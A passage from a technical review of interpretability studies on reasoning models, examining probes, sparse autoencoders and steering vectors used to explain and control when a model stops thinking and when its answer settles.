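A feature's description, such as "the model has finished checking", should predict when the feature will be active in text that wasn't used to write the description. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for single neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 from the descriptions that GPT-4's own scoring had rated highest. The neurons were active on 64% of the examples their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons.

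They also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions implied. If a neuron represents years, for example, copying its value from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another should change which year the model names next. They found no evidence that the neurons had such effects. An equivalent test for a "finished checking" feature would be whether intervening on it makes the model more likely to stop after a check, without changing the answer or garbling the text.

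Most current work looks for features with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested them on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, most of them rarely active. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features. On real language models, autoencoders with some components fixed at or near random values scored about as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72).

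*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features get similar description scores whether the language model is trained or has random parameters. A good description score is therefore not enough to show that a stop feature exists. A proposed stop feature should clearly outperform features from a randomised autoencoder at predicting and changing when the model stops thinking.

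### How much remains unexplained

A tool may find a real cause that accounts for only a small part of the decision. In the earlier example, where the stop margin rose from −3 to 0.5, suppose that cancelling the contribution of one named part takes away 2.1 of the 3.5 points. The other 1.4 points, or 40% of the rise, remain unexplained. (Compensation by other parts could make the named part look less important than it is.)

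*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes a direct test of features. Let *a* be an activation and *â* the version rebuilt from features. Running the model on *â* shows whether the features are sufficient for the task. Running it on the leftover, *a* − *â*, added to the average value of *â* shows whether the features are necessary. If a model still stopped in the same places in the second run, the features would have missed something sufficient for stopping.

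Causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) brought to this field, tests a complete explanation. Researchers write down a simple algorithm, such as "stop if the answer has settled and the sentence has ended", and match each of its variables to a part of the network. They swap the value of "settled" between two traces, in both the algorithm and the network, and compare the results. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the share of swaps with matching results as a measure of how fully the algorithm captures the network.

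The measure depends heavily on how researchers are allowed to match variables to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if the match can be arbitrarily complex. They reached 100% on a language task using networks with random parameters. Restricting the match to linear maps avoids this result, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

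But linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the "carry the one" step of two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. They found a linear map that let them change the tens digit as if they had changed the carry. It combined two unrelated directions, one that differed between sums with and without a carry and another that shifted the output by ten. Ablating both only lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. A supposed "settled answer" variable could mislead researchers in the same way, by combining a direction that merely tracks settled answers with another that triggers stops. Researchers therefore need evidence from ablation as well as high agreement under swaps.

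### A probe that detects "final answer"

A probe could predict 95% of a model's stops on mathematics problems by detecting the phrase "final answer". Some of the checks described above would not expose this. The activations contain information about the phrase, so the probe would beat both the random-label and token-count baselines.

A text search can reveal whether a probe is only detecting a phrase that often precedes stops, because searching for the phrase would then predict stops equally well without access to the network. Such a probe might also raise many false alarms. If the phrase appears four times in a typical trace and the model stops only after the last one, about three in four of the probe's alarms are false. The probe would also fail on programming tasks if those traces end with different words.

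The phrase may still influence when the model stops, because the model may have learned to use the same cue. Researchers could test this by replacing the phrase with a paraphrase where the trial answer has settled, inserting the phrase where the answer has not settled, and checking whether the model stops.

| What causes the stop | Settled answer, phrase replaced | Unsettled answer, phrase inserted |
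|---|---|---|
| Only the phrase | Continues | Stops |
| Only the settled answer | Stops | Continues |
| Either one | Stops | Stops |
| Both together | Continues | Continues |

Real results would be changes in the probability of stopping rather than clear-cut outcomes. The edits also need controls. A paraphrase might itself be a cue, so the experiment needs several different paraphrases, and an inserted phrase needs to be compared with a neutral one that is equally abrupt.

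Even if only the phrase triggers the stop, the model may write the phrase because it has settled on an answer. The settled answer would then cause the stop through the phrase. An operator could control the stop by inserting the phrase early, but the phrase would no longer depend on a settled answer, and the model could stop before solving the problem.

The probe's direction needs a separate test, because the network may detect the phrase through other directions. Researchers could erase the probe's direction in one run and a random direction in another. If only the first erasure lowers the stop margin after "final answer", the network probably uses what the probe detects. If neither does, the probe may have found a copy of the cue that doesn't affect stopping, or the network may have compensated for the loss.

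## Is the length of thinking planned in advance, and can steering change it?

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a reasoning model plans roughly how much it will think before it writes any reasoning. As evidence, they present a probe that predicts the length of the reasoning trace from the question and a steering vector that changes that length.

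### Predicting length from the question

The main experiments used MATH, the larger collection that MATH500 comes from, which has five levels of difficulty. Sheng and colleagues recorded each model's activations at the marker that opens the trace, when the model had read the question but not yet written anything. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe:

predicted number of reasoning tokens = h·w + b,

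where h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They fitted the probe on 90% of the problems and tested it on the rest.

An activation contains thousands of numbers, so ordinary regression could easily pick up coincidences. Sheng and colleagues therefore used Lasso regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (actual length − predicted length)² + α Σ |wᵢ|.

The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. With a higher α, the probe uses fewer of the activation's numbers. Here α was 10.

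In a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the correlation between predicted and actual lengths was 0.84, so the predictions accounted for about 71% of the variance in length (0.84²). In a Llama-based model, the correlation was 0.85. Predictions from the best layers had correlations above 0.8 in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and later layers generally gave better predictions than earlier ones.

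Sheng and colleagues then compared the activations for hard and easy questions. For each level from 2 to 5, they computed a difference-in-means vector:

rᵢ = average activation at level i − average activation at level 1.

The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was around 0.99 in the layer where they were most closely aligned. The vectors for higher difficulty levels were also longer, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the model encodes how much it will reason in the magnitude of a single "pre-allocated" vector.

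The cosines are high partly because all four vectors subtract the same level-1 average. Even if the averages for three levels were perpendicular and equally long, subtracting one from the other two would give vectors with a cosine of 0.5. A value of 0.99 is far above that, so the activations vary with difficulty along almost a single line. But the vectors are differences between hard and easy questions rather than between long and short traces.

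### Difficulty as an alternative explanation

Harder questions produce different activations and longer traces, so a probe could predict length well by detecting difficulty alone. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with traces averaging 1,500 tokens, and half are hard, with traces averaging 6,000, and the standard deviation within each half is 1,500. A probe that only distinguished easy from hard, and predicted the average length for each half, would reach a correlation of 0.83 with actual length.

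Sheng and colleagues' correlations pool all five levels, so they do not rule this out. Neither does their finding that the length probe predicts extra tokens when given the difference-in-means vector. Difficulty and length rose together in the probe's training data, so any direction that represented difficulty would tend to raise the probe's prediction.

A problem's familiarity could have a similar effect. According to Hu and colleagues, Palod and colleagues (2025) found that trace length often reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs.

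Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured how much of the prediction simpler information could explain. They mainly studied chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which write their working as part of the answer, and limited responses to 1,024 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the average errors were:

| Basis of the prediction | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
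| The median length, for every question | 58.7 |
| The question's length and wording | 50.5 |
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |
| The median of nine other responses to the same question | 34.8 |

The question's length and wording account for half of the probe's improvement over predicting the median. The activations contain more information that accounts for the other half, but this could be a better estimate of the question's difficulty rather than a plan for how long to think.

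The last row shows a limit on what a plan could do. The activation at the end of the prompt is identical for every response to the same question, so it cannot explain why one response is longer than another. At most, it can set a typical length, which random sampling and the text written later modify.

Merzouk and colleagues also trained a probe to estimate the remaining length at every position. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, its error was more than one token lower than that of a countdown from the initial estimate. The activations therefore gain information about length as the response develops.

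In Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. This could mean that the model encodes that more work remains, or only that the probe learned to react to that word. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" because their results do not show that the model uses the estimate.

The case for a plan is clearer when the prompt specifies a length. *LARFT* (2026) trained models to follow such instructions and reported that, after training, the deeper layers of one model represented the eventual response length at the first generated token. Reasoning models normally receive no length target.

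### Steering with the difficulty vector

Steering can show more than prediction can, because it changes the activations while the question stays the same. Sheng and colleagues averaged their four vectors into one vector r and replaced each activation h with h + λr at every layer and position, with λ from −0.2 to 0.2.

On three sets of mathematics problems, negative values shortened the traces and usually lowered accuracy. Positive values lengthened them, and moderate ones raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The final answers stayed about the same length.

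The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 67.1%. That is 14 more correct responses out of 240 (eight for each of 30 problems). If Sheng and colleagues chose the best steering strength on the same problems, some of this gain would be due to luck.

They also tested the vector from MATH on GPQA-Diamond. Each cell gives the average number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy:

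| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.1 | No steering | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022; 5.7% | 5,251; 22.3% | 6,998; 33.9% | 7,876; 40.2% | 8,380; 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886; 15.4% | 3,910; 23.2% | 6,366; 50.8% | 5,927; 51.6% | 5,137; 50.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266; 17.4% | 1,613; 19.1% | 5,881; 55.8% | 6,810; 59.8% | 7,274; 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490; 48.4% | 7,368; 59.4% | 8,088; 60.6% | 8,763; 60.2% | 9,863; 55.9% |

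The same setting affected models very differently. A λ of −0.2 cut R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces by 95% but QwQ-32B's by only 20%, although both models are the same size. In the 14-billion-parameter model, positive steering made the traces shorter instead of longer. An operator would therefore have to calibrate the steering for each model and probably for each kind of task.

Besides shortening the reasoning, strong negative steering (−0.2) pushed three of the models' scores well below 25%, which is what guessing would give on four-option questions. Many of their responses probably contained no valid answer.

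Merzouk and colleagues steered with a direction taken from their length probe instead of from a contrast in difficulty. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, steering could shorten the mean response from 227 tokens to 155 or lengthen it to 283. But at an earlier layer, steering towards longer responses made them shorter. The researchers did not compare the direction with random ones or measure accuracy under steering.

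### How a small shift compounds

Sheng and colleagues found that negative steering raised the logit of the token that ends thinking, and positive steering lowered it. Steering affected this token much more than randomly chosen tokens or the token that ends the whole response.

Even a slight change in this logit can matter, because the model has so many opportunities to stop. Suppose that a model can stop only at the end of a sentence and has a 2% chance of doing so each time. The expected length is 1/0.02 = 50 sentences. If steering lowers the chance to 1%, the expected length doubles to 1/0.01 = 100 sentences. The required change in the stop token's logit, with all other logits fixed, is

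ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.7.

Individual traces would still vary widely. With a 1% chance of stopping at each sentence, 22% of traces would end within 25 sentences and 13% would run past 200. Steering could control the average length without controlling the length of any particular trace, and steering along a single direction has so far failed to trigger a stop at a chosen point.

The model in this example has no plan, since its chance of stopping is the same after every sentence. Steering can therefore change the average length even if the model stores no intended length.

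Sheng and colleagues tried to rule out such a simple explanation by multiplying the stop token's logit by a constant. Doubling the logit cut one model's reasoning from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but its answers grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and its accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. Three larger models barely changed. Multiplying the logit by 0.8 produced very long traces and almost no correct answers. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the changes in the logit result from planning and do not cause it.

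But multiplying the stop token's logit is a poor substitute for a small, constant shift, because the change depends on the logit's value. Doubling a logit of 20 raises it by 20, while doubling a logit of −5 lowers it by 5. Multiplying a logit of 30 by 0.8 lowers it by 6, which makes the stop token about 400 times less likely relative to any other token. Subtracting 0.7 at every position would have been a fairer comparison with steering.

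The steering also does not isolate a plan made at the start, because it acts on every position in the trace. It could lengthen the trace by making the model process each step as if the problem were harder, without changing any stored target length.

A more direct test would use two equally difficult questions, one that usually gets long traces and one that usually gets short ones. Researchers would patch the activation at the opening marker from one question into the other and leave later positions unpatched. If the trace length moved toward the other question's usual length while the model still worked on the original question, the case that the model plans its length would be much stronger. The existing results show that typical length is predictable and that sustained steering can change the average, but they don't show that the model sets a length in advance and follows it.

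### Reading progress during the trace

Even without an initial plan, a model might track its progress. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) trained a linear regression to estimate each token's relative position in the trace, so token 600 in a trace of 2,400 has the label 0.25. They used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two datasets, taking 30 problems from each dataset and sampling five responses per problem. When splitting the data into training and test sets, they kept all responses to a problem in the same set.

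Eisenstadt and colleagues call the weights of this regression a thinking progress vector. A small neural network predicted position no better than the linear regression. A recurrent network that also used earlier activations in the trace did better, and the researchers used it to display a progress bar.

Relative position is hard to predict because it depends on text the model has not yet written. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, used far more data, with traces for about 25,000 mathematics problems per model. They divided each trace into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify the part from a single activation. The best probes were right 30–36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which were absent from the training data, the best results fell to 14–25%.

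The drop on long traces suggests that the probes rely partly on the number of tokens so far and on typical trace lengths. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also warn of this. They also trained models to write progress estimates in their traces. On mathematics, the best version was off by an average of 16 percentage points, a smaller error than that of estimates based on token position and average length.

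In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues reduced the activations of Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen to a few dimensions and report that the activations' path completed one turn over a reasoning chain. A slow drift from start to finish would also have its strongest frequency component at one cycle per chain, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that the model keeps track of its position.

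To test whether progress information affects behaviour, Eisenstadt and colleagues added α times the progress vector to the activation, which they called "overclocking". In one example, the unmodified model kept revisiting its answer to a seating problem and was still thinking after 2,048 tokens. With α = 100, it reached the correct answer, 720, in 806 tokens. In another, steering cut the trace to nearly a sixth of its length.

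Where they added the vector limits what these results can show. They added it after the last attention layer so that it would affect the next token without altering the information the network stores for later positions. Apart from a rescaling step, adding a constant vector there raises or lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount. This could shorten traces by favouring concluding words over "Wait", even if the network doesn't normally use an estimate of progress.

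### Lengthening traces that are too short

Steering can also counter premature stops. In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) collected responses to 1,000 GSM8K problems and compared traces of more than 1,000 tokens with those of fewer than 100. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for short traces from the average for long ones. The difference could represent length, but it could also represent difficulty or a style with more doubts and checks.

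In three distilled models, adding this vector lengthened the traces and subtracting it shortened them. Shorter traces consistently lowered accuracy. Longer ones raised GSM8K accuracy by about 10 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by about 10 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the hardest MATH problems, longer traces did not reliably improve accuracy.

When Sun and colleagues steered one layer at a time, the middle layers had the largest effect on length, but Sheng and colleagues' probe predicted length best from later layers. The layers that best predict length are therefore not necessarily the ones where steering changes it most.

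ThinkEdit then makes the change permanent by editing the model's parameters. The method ranks attention heads by how strongly their average output points towards short reasoning and selects the top 2%. With v as the length direction scaled to a length of 1, it changes each selected head's output matrix W to

W(I − vvᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. The head can then no longer write anything along that direction, but the rest of its output stays the same. The edit affects about 0.1% of the model's parameters.

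GSM8K accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.5% in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 82.3% to 89.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Average trace length across all responses rose by only 3.5% and 3.6%, respectively. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.3% even though average trace length fell by 6.7%, so more thinking overall cannot explain that gain.

The edit did lengthen the shortest traces. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the shortest 5% of traces on the hardest MATH problems grew from 618 tokens to 791, and their accuracy rose from 79% to 96%. The shortest 5% may come from different problems before and after the edit, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit for any given problem.

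As a side effect, the edit raised the smallest model's accuracy on elementary mathematics questions from 68.5% to 86.2%. Sun and colleagues found that the edited model followed the multiple-choice format more reliably than the original, which sometimes ignored it. The selected heads therefore affect more than the length of thinking.

### Shortening traces without losing useful checks

Steering vectors that shorten traces may likewise change more than length. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) builds its vector by pairing the model's own verbose reasoning on a problem with a concise version that GPT-4o wrote using less ordinary language and more mathematics. This pairing controls for the problem's difficulty, but the two traces differ in writing style as well as length.

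More effective steering may also weaken a model's other abilities. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, used sparse-autoencoder features to steer models towards safer responses, and found that steering at the layers where it worked best also reduced general ability more.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested steering on much larger models. The method uses a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko took 35 points in a single trace where the next paragraph began with a doubt, such as "Wait". In each description, he replaced the prediction of what would come next with a prediction that the solution would continue. He then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and averaged the differences between them to get one steering direction.

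The software added this direction at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, the added vector was as long as the activation, which is a large intervention. The model generated 45.8% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 31.3% fewer on MATH500, while its accuracy fell by 0.8 and 3.1 percentage points.

Vitenko mapped the direction into larger Qwen3 models and tuned its strength for each. At every size up to 235 billion parameters, steering saved 30–35% of tokens on 400 MATH questions but lowered accuracy on harder competition problems by 3–7 points. These models go well beyond the usual 32 billion parameters, although Qwen3 dates from 2025.

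At full strength, the 1.7-billion-parameter model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses to the hard problems. Counting English words such as "Wait" would therefore miss some of the checking that remained.

Many of the checks had little value. In 1,000 traces from the small model, the trial answer was already correct before 42.6% of the paragraphs that began with doubt, and the check left it unchanged in 97% of those cases. But at one of the points that Vitenko used to build the direction, the doubt exposed an error. The model had calculated an area of 624, but the problem gave 288.

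A probe could predict, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether a useful check was about to begin, but two attempts to make the steering more selective did not improve the balance between accuracy and length. The fixed direction reduced checks regardless of whether the model needed them.

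## Can probes show when the model has settled on an answer?

If a model stopped thinking because its answer had settled, it would be much easier to explain when it stops. To test whether this happens, researchers first need to find the settling point, after which the model's answer no longer changes. They can locate it in a finished trace by forcing the model to answer at several points. Probes might also detect it from the activations while the model is still thinking.

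### Finding the settling point

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut each trace after every sentence, added the stop token and the opening words of an answer, and recorded how the model completed it. A trace of n sentences gives n + 1 trial answers, from A₀, the answer without any reasoning, to Aₙ. The last change comes at

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁,

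and the answer has settled from sentence t* + 1 onwards. If the trial answers are C, C, B, C, D, D, D, the answer settles after the fourth sentence.

The switch to B and straight back is a common kind of noise. It happened about one to two times per trace on multiple-choice questions and three to six times on problems with numerical answers. A single stray answer near the end of a trace would move the settling point there, so Datta and colleagues also computed a smoothed version that accepts a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences. The smoothed results for Qwen3-4B were:

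| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change (share of trace) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 867 (43%) |
| Numerical answer | 23.5% | 1,193 (52%) |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 (45%) |
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 856 (57%) |

Across the tasks, the answer changed in 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. The 32% depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since thinking changed most of the numerical answers and almost none of the tool choices. The token counts appear to exclude traces in which the answer never changed, because every token in those traces would count. If so, the token average for tool choices comes from about a dozen traces, and the model did more thinking in total after settling on an answer than the 760-token average suggests.

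On three much harder benchmarks, including the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, 32–67% of the reasoning tokens still came after the last change in the answer.

A correct trial answer may still change. Brown and colleagues give the example of a pie-chart problem whose answer is 107 degrees. Qwen3-4B's trial answer was 107 after 1,235 tokens, changed to 106, then returned to 107 at token 1,573 and stayed there. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines a model's "commitment point" as the first correct trial answer, which here would come 338 tokens before the settling point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measures both by checking whether the model can give the correct answer at a given point and whether it still does at every later check.

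Trial answers have weaknesses too. The model may ignore the instruction and keep calculating, and its "answer" then includes reasoning that was not in the trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* therefore limits most trial answers to 16 tokens and discards those that resume the calculation. Forcing an answer also pushes the model to choose when it might otherwise have kept several options open. The settling point therefore reflects what the model would answer if interrupted, and the model may never have made anything like a decision there.

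### A sudden rise in confidence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured confidence as well as the answer itself. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on MATH500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. After each sentence i, they forced an answer and recorded pᵢ, the probability of its most likely first token. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that brings the largest rise:

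i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the confidence is 0.10 before any reasoning and 0.12, 0.20, 0.88 and 0.90 after four successive sentences. The rises are 0.02, 0.08, 0.68 and 0.02, so the boundary is the third sentence.

The formula gives a boundary for every trace, even one in which confidence climbs steadily. The evidence that confidence usually rises abruptly comes from GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500. The largest rise in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and most confidence values were close to either the starting level or the final one.

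The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Across benchmarks, Gemma reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

A large rise could also mark sudden confidence in an answer that the model later abandons. To check for this, Scalena and colleagues set a threshold halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence after the full trace, which would be 0.50 in the example. They label a sentence "no-guess" if confidence is at or below the threshold. If confidence is above it, the sentence is a "final-guess" when the trial answer matches the final one and a "mid-guess" when it does not. On MATH500, GPT-OSS-20B's traces with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as those without (about 690 tokens versus 310). Mid-guesses almost disappeared after the boundary, so for this model the boundary and the settling point are usually close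 together.

It is hard to tell from the wording of a trace whether the model has passed the boundary. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it.

These results cover only selected traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which probably removed many of the cases where Datta and colleagues found no change. They also dropped traces in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. All the remaining traces therefore had a rise of at least 0.5, and most must have ended with the correct answer. This means we can learn little from the boundary's position in these traces about models that settle on a wrong answer or never become confident.

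A third exclusion removed traces in which two different answers began with the same token. For example, if 49 and 420 both start with the token "4", the probability of that token does not distinguish them. This affected about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's traces on AIME 2025.

### Do the later sentences matter?

If the answer has settled at the boundary, errors introduced after it should do less damage than errors introduced before it. Scalena and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B's AIME 2025 traces by changing a share of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction and forcing a new answer. The table shows how often the original answer survived:

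| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary, later text removed | Changes after the boundary, earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. But the two conditions differ in more than the position of the errors. The model still had a complete, intact derivation when the errors came late, but when they came early, the later text was removed, so the model couldn't use it to notice a mistake or find the result again. Testing early errors with the later text left in place would show how much of the gap comes from removing that text.

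The last column also counts against a strict reading of "epiphenomenal". Changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the model must still use that part of the trace when it answers. The later sentences may only repeat a settled result when they are unaltered, but a mistake in them can still change the answer.

### A probe for the stage of reasoning

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes too much compute while a model is in use, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to predict the three labels from activations. The probe learns how to weight the activations at the end of each recent sentence and combines them with the activation from the current one. They trained it on half of the MATH500 traces and counted a detection when it predicted a final guess twice in a row.

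| Model | Detected at or soon after the boundary | Detected too early | Never detected | Too early on the other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 6% | 0% | 3–20% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 16% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0–21% |

The first three columns of results are for MATH500. The paper's appendix gives much better figures for Gemma, with 95% detected and none missed. It is unclear why the two sets of figures differ.

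Early detections are the more harmful errors, because stopping the model there would force an answer before it has settled. The probe found the exact boundary sentence in only 4–27% of MATH500 traces. It is better at detecting that a model has passed its boundary than at locating the boundary.

Waiting for more evidence before stopping preserves more accuracy but saves fewer tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, stopping the first time the probe predicted a final guess saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the original accuracy. Requiring five such predictions in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

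A much simpler linear probe can also work. Datta and colleagues trained one on the activation at the end of a single sentence to predict whether the current trial answer would match the final answer. On Qwen3-4B, it saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. One probe trained on all four tasks did about as well as separate probes for each. However, they compared these probes only with stopping at random, so it is unclear how well stopping based on token count alone would have done.

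All these probes learn from forced answers, so they have the same weaknesses as that method. They might also rely on telltale phrases. Comparing them with a reader that sees only the words can show whether they do.

### Performative reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. It tests three ways of predicting, at each point in the trace, which of four options the model will finally choose: a probe on the activations, a forced answer from the model itself, and a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reads the text so far. The paper calls reasoning "performative" when the model is already strongly confident in its final answer but keeps writing without revealing it.

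Accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. A linear probe on one token's activation identified DeepSeek-R1's final option 32% of the time, barely above chance. An attention probe, which learns how to weight the activations of all tokens so far, reached 88%. The same attention probe trained on random labels scored 28%. The answer is therefore present in the activations, but not at every token.

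On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start of the trace, while the text reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, whose questions usually need several steps of reasoning, all three methods started much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the text reader improved along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, whose slopes differed by 0.435 and 0.227.

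When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe was over 90% confident in the final option as soon as the model had read the question. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first favoured an answer that fits Python 2. The probe's prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

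Part of the gap between the probe and the text reader comes from the text reader's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it to return "N/A" unless the text clearly favoured an option, and to prefer this to an early guess. A reader that guessed earlier would have narrowed the gap. The word "performative" can suggest pretence, but there is no evidence of that here. Training rewards correct answers and gives the model little incentive to state them early.

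Written doubt does tend to accompany internal uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Changes of course, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, were about half as frequent per step in these traces as in the others. But they did not reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's confidence, so a single "Wait" is poor evidence that the answer is changing.

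Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model's thinking early. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's performance and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% and saved half of the tokens. The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA. In these tests the probe supplied the answer, and the model wrote nothing after the stop. The result shows that the activations contain the answer early, but results could differ when the model has to write its own answer.

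### How widely does early settling apply?

A model often settles early on whether to refuse or comply with a request, too. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained linear probes on the activation at the first thinking token of four open-weight models. The probes predicted whether the final response would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95. The first word alone was much less predictive, so the probes did not simply recognise an opening phrase. The outcome rarely changed after about the first 20% of the trace. In about 74% of the passages that seemed to weigh the decision, the model would already have given the same kind of response at least 95% of the time.

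*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model that can act or abstain. A probe for the model's decision had an AUROC of 0.64–0.68 at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the trace, no better than a baseline that used only text. The AUROC jumped to 0.976 at the end of the trace, but by then the model had written its explanation, and the probe could have been detecting the decision from that.

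*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each tenth of the trace. In nearly all the models tested, this probability kept rising until the end, which suggests that the models were using the whole trace. But an average can rise smoothly even if every answer settles suddenly. If each of 100 traces jumped from no confidence to full confidence at a single sentence, and the jumps were spread evenly from start to finish, the average would rise in a straight line. The gradual improvement on GPQA in Boppana and colleagues' study could have the same explanation, so only measurements within individual traces can show whether answers form gradually.

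### Detecting the first appearance of the answer

In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) looked for the first place where the model's reasoning reaches its eventual answer, rather than forcing answers. A second language model read each finished trace, found that place and checked the passage it had chosen. They labeled every token before that place 0 and every later token 1.

Nagle and colleagues then trained a probe on four Qwen3 and Ministral 3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The probe consists of one transformer layer, copied from the end of the reasoning model, and a small classifier. It makes a prediction at every token, and the software ends the thinking once most of the last ten predictions are 1. Stopping this way shortened traces by an average of 14–55% across benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. For Qwen3-8B, the predicted point was typically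 within about seven tokens of the labelled one. The average time per MATH500 problem fell from 33 seconds to 14, even though running the probe slowed generation by about 11%.

Nagle and colleagues also found that, averaged over 3,200 traces, the model's confidence in its next token changed sharply when the answer first appeared. In a single trace, noise usually hid this change. The frequency of some words also changed, with "hmm" more common before the answer and "another" more common after it.

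How much the probe shortens reasoning depends partly on whether it was trained on similar tasks. When Nagle and colleagues trained it only on programming problems and tested it on GPQA, the reasoning traces were still 96% of their original length. The probe usually let the model keep reasoning, which protects accuracy but saves very few tokens.

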